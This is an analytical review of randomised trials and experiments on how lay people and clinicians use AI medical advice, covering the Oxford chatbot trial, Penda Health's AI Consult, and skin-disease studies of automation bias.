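The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all older models from 2024. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had retired the version in the trial and that its current models answer health questions significantly better. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, replies in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models were already so accurate that better medical knowledge could hardly have helped. He says the problem was their interaction with people.

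This answer is good for conditions, where the models scored 95% alone, but weak for dispositions, where they scored 56% and a better model could have given its users much better advice. The paper makes more cautious claims than Mahdi does. It treats the results as a lower bound on what newer models can do, and says it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

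OpenAI also says that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version, according to The Star. This directly addresses the failure in the gallstones conversation. Bean told the newspaper that chatbots should ask such questions, as doctors do, because users shouldn't have to compose a perfect description. But the figure is OpenAI's own, and it measures how often the models ask questions, not whether users make better decisions. Follow-up questions also don't help a user who has received three suggestions and can't tell which one to take seriously.

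**The Oxford participants weren't ill.** Bean and colleagues gave them invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and accept that this left out the stress of a real emergency. Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, points out that people may talk differently to a chatbot about their own health. Somebody in pain can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to keep asking. On the other hand, a frightened patient doesn't have the tidy description of symptoms that the participants were given. Bean and colleagues propose moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in this kind.

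The participants were paid £2.25 for an online task and may have hurried, which could explain part of why chatbot users did worse than the models alone. Haste less easily explains why the control group identified conditions better than chatbot users, because the controls came from the same website and received the same payment. Haste could have harmed chatbot users more than people using a search engine, since a chatbot requires a written description while a search needs only a few words, but patients at home may hurry too and have the same problem. Dropout can't explain the control group's lead, because a similar number of people in each group, between 20 and 30, reached the scenarios but left before finishing.

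Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) disclose in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that Prolific also helped to fund the trial. Prolific recruits people for studies, so it stands to gain if developers accept the paper's main recommendation to test chatbots on real users. The paper says the funders had no part in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

**The control group could search the web.** Chatbots might have beaten no help at all, but few people at home have to choose between a chatbot and no help. The result depends on what a search finds. Comments from the control group suggest that many searches ended at the NHS website, which is free and written for patients. People in countries without such a site might gain more from a chatbot, or lose less.

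This comparison is also becoming harder to repeat. In autumn 2024, few search results included AI-written summaries. Someone who searches for symptoms today will often read an LLM's answer before reaching any website, so many people in a new control group told to search as usual would also get advice from an LLM.

Doctors had put all the necessary facts into the scenarios, so 95% is the accuracy of a model that has received a doctor's account of the case. This supports the view of Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg, who told heise that the comparison with models "alone" is somewhat misleading. Her own reason was that people with experience of LLMs probably wrote the queries, but the queries consisted of the scenarios and the same two questions that participants answered, so writing them took no skill at prompting.

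### Newer models and real symptoms

No published trial appears to have scored the medical decisions of lay people using a 2026 model against those of a control group. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care. They relied mostly on people's reports of their own use and perceptions, and on ratings of chatbot answers. Some experiments in the review asked people whether they would follow a chatbot's advice, and people were less willing to follow it than a doctor's. Such studies can't show whether people chose better care with a chatbot.

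*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest 2026 trial, which involved people with real symptoms. Google researchers offered symptom conversations through the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026 and randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash with no special instructions except to stick to health, so the user guided the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four drew out more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses. Two used the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse, and two generated their own.

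The researchers then asked participants what diagnosis a healthcare provider had given them, and 1,228 people reported one. Clinicians assessed 517 of their conversations with the chatbot, counting it as right if the reported diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-guided one, by 27.6% on average. The versions that asked standard medical questions were right 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

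This supports the Oxford explanation for why the models did worse in conversation. If people leave out symptoms because they don't know what matters, a chatbot that asks questions should do better than one that waits for information, and it did with real patients. The result also weakens the objection that only people with invented symptoms give poor descriptions.

But the trial assessed only the chatbot's list. Breda and colleagues had no group without AI and didn't score what participants decided to do, so their results don't conflict with Oxford's. People who talked to an interviewing chatbot might still have failed to use its better suggestions, as many Oxford participants did. The trial also relied on diagnoses from the small minority of participants who reported one, and it didn't assess urgency.

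Newer systems still have trouble judging urgency in tests without users, as the Mount Sinai team found in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The test format may account for some of these failures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared five models' answers to messages written as patients might write them. The models were six to seven points more accurate when they could answer freely than when they had to use a fixed format. The Oxford researchers also made the models pick from five options, so their 56.3% may somewhat underestimate how accurate the advice a user could get would be.

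In the same comparison, the models were less accurate when the patient's message was short. With the fixed format, they were right 66.1% of the time when the message was realistic and 61.2% when it was minimal. Better models may therefore lose less accuracy when a patient gives little detail, but still lose some.

In the German trial, the other randomised trial of decisions, reading ChatGPT's answers didn't help people decide better, even with full descriptions. Both trials found roughly no improvement in people's choices about what level of care to seek. However, they used models from 2024 or earlier, and neither can rule out a benefit from a chatbot that judges urgency well.

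### A larger trial in China

A much larger trial could test the Oxford result. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 adults from mainland China, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. They finished collecting data in July 2025 but don't appear to have published any results.

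Each participant read one of 48 short cases, 12 at each of four levels of urgency. They listed up to three possible causes and chose between immediate care, seeing a doctor within a day, seeing a doctor within a week and care at home. They then used either DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, or a search engine, and answered again. The search group could use Baidu, Google or Bing, but no named chatbot.

The design fixes two weaknesses of the Oxford trial. Because everyone answers before using a tool, the researchers can measure how people do without help and compare each person's two answers. The study also uses 48 cases, so a few unusual ones are much less likely to determine the result. The team also gave the cases to 33 experienced physicians and to four models, including two versions of DeepSeek. The only group missing for a full comparison of lay and expert users is physicians working with the AI.

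The results will call for caution when they appear, because the researchers registered the trial in November 2025, more than four months after it ended, according to another copy of the registry entry (Syfrah, 2025). The entry therefore can't prove that they chose their outcome measures before seeing the data.

They also excluded people who finished implausibly fast, but set the limit at three minutes for the search group and six for the DeepSeek group. Somebody who took four minutes would therefore be counted in the search group but excluded from the DeepSeek group. Using a chatbot may well take longer than searching, which would justify a higher limit. But if people who rush make worse decisions, the rule would remove more of them from the DeepSeek group and make the chatbot look better than it was. The researchers could check this by reporting the results again with everyone included.

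## Do clinicians do better with AI advice?

In most of the recent trials, clinicians do better with AI advice than without it, but they still score well below the model alone. So a lack of medical training can't fully explain why people in the Oxford trial benefited so little from their chatbots.

### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known result dates from late 2023, when Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their normal references, such as Google or the medical site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the doctor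 was in.

Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 18 points higher than doctors without it, so the doctors who used it got little of the possible gain.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors wrote poorer prompts than the researchers, who had refined theirs over several attempts. Fourteen of the 50 doctors had used an LLM at most once. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because it rewarded full written answers, and a doctor with ten minutes per case may not write down everything she has considered. Clinicians had also already selected and summarised the facts of each case, which is one reason the researchers warn against letting an LLM diagnose without a doctor.

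### Why good advice may not help an expert

An experiment with 227 professional radiologists shows that experts can take accurate advice into account and still gain nothing. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked the radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The AI, an image classifier rather than an LLM, gave a probability for each abnormality. The researchers varied whether a radiologist saw these probabilities and whether she saw the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. They judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

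The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's predictions, which helped when those predictions were very confident and did harm when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses log odds (the logarithm of the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent), because separate pieces of evidence then simply add up:

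*final log odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading*

A radiologist who correctly combines the AI's prediction with her own reading sets both *b* and *d* to 1, and counts as evidence from the AI only what it adds to her reading. The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement (*b* was smaller than *d*). They also treated its prediction as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. If a faint shadow makes both the radiologist and the AI suspect fluid in the chest, the AI's agreement adds little, but she counts the shadow twice. Giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced its benefit, whereas double counting can leave a radiologist worse off than if she had never seen the prediction.

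Other kinds of AI help in imaging have worked well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, software that flags possible growths during the procedure raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor can check such a flag at once by looking at the spot. A probability for a whole X-ray is harder to check, which may partly explain why it helped less.

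### Trials in which doctors gained

The result from Goh and colleagues prompted Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) to build a version of GPT-4 with instructions to collaborate with doctors on a diagnosis, which they tested in *From Tool to Teammate*. Doctors scored 85% with one way of working with the AI and 82% with another, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Both trials used GPT-4, so the larger gain in this trial probably came more from how the doctors and the tool worked together than from a better model.

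*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial on kidney disease. Ninety-seven doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, named up to three diagnoses for each of a series of complex cases. They were right 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time after seeing suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time.

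| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Uplift | Lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 2 | 16 |
| Everett and colleagues, lower-scoring workflow | 75% | 82% | 90% | 7 | 8 |
| Everett and colleagues, higher-scoring workflow | 75% | 85% | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 20.3 | 19.6 |

In the kidney trial, the doctors who had AI answered each case once before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, so the researchers could see how the suggestions changed their answers. In 178 instances, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers. In the other 93, they read the correct diagnosis but did not use it, much like many of the Oxford participants.

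Endocrinologists behaved similarly in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, by Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026). Their system, PULSE, searches the medical literature before it answers. On 82 difficult cases, most of them rare diseases, its first diagnosis was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 34.6% for junior specialists. When five junior specialists saw its advice and tried again, they corrected only 35% to 47% of their initial errors.

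In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw any suggestion, 12 points below the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or they may have been slightly less skilled. In either case, the 20-point difference between the groups is a safer estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

The comparison group in the kidney trial also had no other resources to consult, which probably exaggerates the benefit. The same is true of a Spanish study that is otherwise more realistic, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026). In it, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors had to draw out the symptoms themselves, while the AI listened and suggested diagnoses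 and further questions. The doctors' final three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the tool, among its authors' affiliations.

Doctors' training and the format of the advice also seem to matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of the advice strongly affected whether doctors improved. Neither the LLM's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved their accuracy.

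Medical students fall between lay users and experts, and they can gain a great deal from AI advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with an LLM chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the LLM were right and none of the others were. A few years of training may be enough for students to recognise a good suggestion they couldn't have produced themselves, but this is a guess, because no lay group worked through the same cases.

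*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026), a meta-analysis older than most of these trials, gives a less optimistic picture. Its search, which ran to June 2025, found ten studies that compared clinicians working with and without an LLM. Only two had diagnosis and management scores that could be combined. Together they showed a gain of 4.9 points with an LLM, but a new study's result might plausibly fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. LLMs improved the quality of documentation, but rates of factual error were about 26% to 36%.

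### How AI Consult reads the notes

Nearly all of these studies used written or simulated cases. The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years of medical training who diagnoses and prescribes independently.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the clinical officer's notes during the visit. In the first version, from February 2024, clinical officers had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The current version runs in the background. Each time the clinical officer finishes part of the electronic record, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. GPT-4o also receives a summary of local guidelines and examples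 of what should count as serious. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

Green in AI Consult means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinical officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinical officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but they can keep their original decision. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example in which a blood test showed anaemia but the clinical officer had recorded only tonsillitis. AI Consult pointed out the anaemia, and the clinical officer added it to the diagnosis.

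The timing of the checks mattered. Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinical officer had often told the patient the plan and found it awkward to take it back.

### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared the two halves over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

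The study's other figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. These rates are very high, and they depend heavily on the rater. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than they would have by chance.

During the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues whose alerts were hidden, and any reduction in diagnostic or treatment errors was too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then appointed enthusiasts at each clinic to coach their colleagues and showed clinicians how they ranked against one another. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed near 40% among the others. The 16% and 13% reductions come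 from this later period.

The raters saw only the notes, so a fuller note can make the same care look better. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. The largest improvement, a 32% fall in errors in taking the patient's history, was in the area where longer notes would improve the ratings most.

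OpenAI funded the study, employed several of its authors, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

### The same tool in a randomised trial

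A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), measured what happened to patients more carefully. It was a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign groups of patients rather than individuals. Each group was the patients of one clinical officer, because an officer who had learned from the tool's alerts couldn't forget them when seeing the next patient. The team assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

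The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed each reported event without knowing whether the clinical officer had used the AI.

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinical officers with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis, a comprehensive note and an appropriate treatment plan, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But treatment failed in 102 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 (2.0%) without it.

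The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjustment for clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The two results can differ because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Adjustment is the right approach, but the result was still not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. It says the decrease wasn't significant, but readers couldn't tell from it that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

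Clinical officers did not follow much of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified in 72% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to see its effect in ordinary practice.

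The Gates Foundation funded this trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing AI Consult but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Why fewer errors need not mean fewer treatment failures

A rough calculation suggests that the trial was too small to detect the benefit AI Consult was likely to have. Suppose that every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and that AI Consult prevented 13% of errors, as in the earlier study. If the prevented errors were as dangerous as the rest, failures would fall by 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%, or 12 fewer among some 4,700 patients. The real fall would probably be smaller, since some patients get worse despite correct treatment. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, told NPR that a trial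 would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks, including many who receive the wrong treatment, such as an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold. Untreated anaemia or high blood pressure may do no visible harm for months, so an alert that catches either condition could be valuable without making a visible difference by day 14.

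Patients may also be satisfied with poor treatment. In the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients presumably wanted a medicine they didn't need. A measure that depends partly on whether patients come back can therefore fail to show an improvement in prescribing.

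It is also possible that AI Consult improved the notes more than the care. The randomised trial found no significant difference in the use of malaria drugs or of antibiotics for fever, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved too few patients to settle the matter. However, at least some prescriptions seem to have changed, because spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

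### What the professional setting supplies

Besides having medical training, clinicians can act on AI advice by examining the patient. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. AI Consult flagged his high heart rate and advised her to check his heart. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert was useful because she could examine him straight away, which a parent at home couldn't have done.

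The alert also depended on someone measuring and recording the boy's heart rate. Penda's clinicians fill in a structured record, and AI Consult raises a red alert if vital signs are missing. But in three of the 12 safety incidents that staff reported during the 2025 study, AI Consult couldn't have changed the outcome, because the notes lacked the necessary details or the patient had left early. Some Oxford participants also left out symptoms, and they had no form to prompt them.

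AI Consult only comments on decisions a clinician is already making. The clinical officer has usually formed a view before an alert appears, and can judge whether the alert justifies changing it. A lay user who asks a general chatbot often has no prior view to compare with the answer.

The clinical officer is also responsible for the decision. Sánchez notes that an identified, licensed clinician is accountable for a clinical judgement, whereas responsibility for an AI system's output is spread among its developers and users. At Penda, managers could see when clinicians left serious alerts unresolved and coach them. Nobody does this for a patient who reads a chatbot's warning and doesn't act on it.

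None of these trials tested each advantage separately. The radiology experiment comes closest, since the clinical history improved accuracy and the AI's predictions didn't. Penda's clinicians used the alerts much better after coaching, but by then they also had more practice, and Penda had made the software faster. Comparing clinicians with lay users therefore measures the combined effect of training and workplace. A doctor who asks a chatbot about her own sore calf at home still has her training, but she has no complete record, no colleague to examine her and nobody to notice if she ignores the advice.

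## When the AI is wrong, who notices?

People can misuse AI advice by ignoring it when it is right or by following it when it is wrong. Lay users ought to be more prone to the second error, called automation bias, because they know less that could contradict the advice. In the largest experiments on this question, which used pictures of skin disease, wrong advice made laypeople much less accurate but barely lowered physicians' accuracy. However, physicians had very few correct answers to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall much. The result is therefore weaker evidence that they noticed the AI's mistakes than it first appears.

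### The skin-disease experiments

Xu, Hu and colleagues report two experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A short tutorial first taught them the usual warning signs, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. Each person saw 12 images, half of them melanomas. An image classifier also judged each image, and the researchers chose the images so that it was right on exactly ten.

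The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each, in order. Most of the images showed one of four diseases, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma that affects the skin. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students. A second classifier was right on about 79% of the images, again because the researchers had selected them. In ordinary testing, its accuracy on the four main diseases was about 48%.

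Everyone received one of four kinds of support, assigned at random. Some saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence level. Others also saw either a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, three similar images from the classifier's training data, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images.

A classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers gave its conclusion to GPT-4V and asked for a short list of supporting reasons, even when the conclusion was wrong, so GPT-4V had no opportunity to disagree. Xu and colleagues accept that their instructions may have made GPT-4V's tone more confident. A chatbot that reached its own diagnosis might express more doubt.

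Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction and again afterwards, while the other half saw the prediction first. The before-and-after figures come only from the first group, because the second group never gave an unaided answer.

### What laypeople gained and lost

Laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI classifier's help, but this was still about 7.5 points below the 83.3% the classifier achieved alone. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which could easily be due to chance.

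The average combines a gain when the AI was right with a loss when it was wrong. The table gives the change in laypeople's accuracy in percentage points. Its last column shows how often the AI would have to be right for the gains to equal the losses.

| Support | AI right | AI wrong | All images | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
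| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the study, says LLM explanations produced a gain of about 13% when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong. These figures are percentage points. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images, and weighting the gain and loss accordingly (10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1) gives about 7.7, which matches the overall gain.

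The evidence that wrong advice hurts laypeople is strong, but the differences between the four kinds of support are less certain. LLM explanations produced a larger gain and a larger loss than the bare prediction, but neither difference was statistically significant. The gap between gain and loss was also wider with LLM explanations, and that difference was significant, though only modestly (p ≈ 0.03).

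In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the model hurts performance more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right. People began with far more correct answers than incorrect ones, so they had more to lose from wrong advice than to gain from right advice, even if they found both equally convincing.

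Suppose laypeople started at about 70% accuracy both on the images the AI got right and on those it got wrong. Right advice with an LLM explanation then raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, about 45% of the possible 30. Wrong advice lowered it by 21.1 points, about 30% of the possible 70. By this rough measure, laypeople were somewhat more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice. But the images the AI got wrong may have been harder for people too. If laypeople started at only about 47% on those, the two rates would be almost equal, and laypeople would have shown hardly any ability to tell good advice from bad.

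### How accurate the AI has to be

If *p* is the share of cases that the AI gets right, the effect of advice with an LLM explanation on laypeople is:

*change in accuracy = 13.4 × p − 21.1 × (1 − p)*

The result is positive when *p* is greater than 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. These users would lose about 4 points with an AI that was right half the time, gain 3 points with one that was right 70% of the time, and gain 10 with one that was right 90% of the time.

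The break-even point is nearly the same for all four kinds of support, because written explanations increased the gain and the loss in similar proportions. They made people follow the AI more, which helps on average if the AI is accurate enough. At 83% accuracy, people with LLM explanations gained about three points more than people who saw only the prediction, although this could be due to chance.

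The calculation assumes that laypeople would gain and lose just as much per case if the AI were better or worse. They might not, since people who see an AI make obvious mistakes are likely to trust it less. It also assumes the same mix of images, half of them melanomas, surely a much larger share than among the moles people photograph at home.

**Some mistakes do more harm than others**, but the formula weights them all equally. With an AI that is right 83% of the time, the advice would do more harm than good if losing a correct answer were more than about 3.2 times as bad as gaining one is good. That could happen if most of the AI's correct advice reassured people about harmless moles and most of its wrong advice reassured them about melanomas. The experiment gives some reason to worry about this, since the gains and losses on melanomas nearly cancelled out.

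An AI's accuracy can also vary widely between types of case, as the triage audits found. The 61% from the mole experiment doesn't apply directly to triage, but an AI could be well above its break-even point on average and well below it on emergencies. A lay user may not know which type of case she has.

### Why an explanation can mislead a novice

One mole in the experiment was harmless but looked irregular, and the classifier labeled it a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease, but it often relied on ambiguous ones. A dermatologist knows that harmless moles can be lopsided too. The participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, and most of them probably knew little else about melanoma, so nothing they knew contradicted the explanation.

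Xu and colleagues argue that a physician checks an explanation against a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a layperson uses it to form an opinion. For a less experienced user, Xu told Columbia DBMI, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". A heat map or a set of similar images leaves the viewer to work out what it means, while a written explanation provides a finished argument. A written explanation may also change what people see, since someone who reads about an irregular border may find one in a blurry photograph.

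The experiments didn't observe how people reasoned, so this account is an interpretation, but some of the results fit it. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, laypeople gained roughly 9 to 12 points more from poor LLM explanations than from poor explanations that used similar images or heat maps. When the AI was wrong, LLM explanations worsened laypeople's calibration, so their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Among physicians, they improved calibration.

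Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. But the paper's significant results on quality compare LLM text with other kinds of explanation, and don't show that vague text persuaded people more than precise text.

Experts who can check an explanation might gain more from it than from a bare prediction. The physicians gained 17.7 points with LLM explanations and 25.8 with the prediction alone, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. They were generalists looking at diseases they rarely identified without help, so they may not have known enough to check the reasons. Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, though only 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

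### Can laypeople tell an accurate answer from an inaccurate one?

Laypeople also seem to have trouble judging written medical answers. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar et al., 2024) compared people's ratings of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and inaccurate AI answers.

| Source of the answer | Trustworthiness | Completeness and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 4.26 | 4.03 |
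| Inaccurate AI | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctors | 3.85 | 3.55 |

People trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers and 0.2 points below the accurate ones, a small gap given that individual ratings typically varied by about a full point around the average.

Someone who rates a wrong answer as trustworthy may still call a doctor. But participants in the Oxford trial, who had to make decisions, were also poor at identifying the relevant conditions among a chatbot's suggestions.

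People can also become more confident while remaining mostly wrong. Lutton (2026) describes a trial in which people tried to name skin conditions from photographs. Those who used an AI tool were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who searched the web. The AI users were also more confident, but they had no better understanding of the next steps for care.

### Did the physicians notice?

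In the skin-disease experiments, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. When all three of their diagnoses were counted, accuracy rose from 16.1% to about 60%. When the AI was wrong, no kind of support changed their accuracy much. Nearly all of their gain therefore came from images the AI got right, where the accuracy of their first diagnosis must have risen by about 27 points.

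Xu and colleagues describe this as resilience to the AI's mistakes. But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could fall by at most 11.5 points. If half of them answered before seeing the AI, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, there were only about 22 correct answers in the whole experiment for wrong advice to overturn. The same calculation for laypeople gives more than 400. If wrong advice had overturned 30% of the physicians' correct answers, which is roughly the share estimated for laypeople, the physicians' accuracy would have fallen by only about 3.5 points, and an experiment of this size could easily have missed that.

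Accuracy also doesn't capture much of the automation bias that could occur in the physicians' task. Suppose a physician first types psoriasis, then changes her answer to Lyme disease because the AI suggests it, when the patient has neither. She has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy hasn't changed because she was wrong both times. She couldn't switch from one wrong answer to another if the only choices were harmless and melanoma. The laypeople who searched the web in the trial that Lutton describes were right only 7.9% of the time. A group like them would also have looked resilient by this measure, because their accuracy could hardly fall.

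Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks aren't directly comparable, which is why they recruited the medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers called participants deferential if they were never right on an image that the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. It was also about 7 percentage points higher among people who knew less about skin disease.

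The comparison with students is the study's best evidence that expertise protects people, because students and physicians did the same task. But the "deferential" label also captures a lack of skill. A student who ignored the AI completely would count as deferential if she couldn't diagnose the images it got wrong. No laypeople did this task, so the experiment can't show that students fall between laypeople and physicians, though that is plausible.

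The same label affects another of the study's conclusions, that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential laypeople were right 65.8% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, compared with 72.5% for the others. Part of this difference follows from how the label is defined, since people who are good at judging moles are more likely to get at least one of the AI's mistakes right. The deferential group also gained more from the AI, about 9 points compared with 4. Someone who is right two thirds of the time will usually do better by copying a classifier that is right five times in six.

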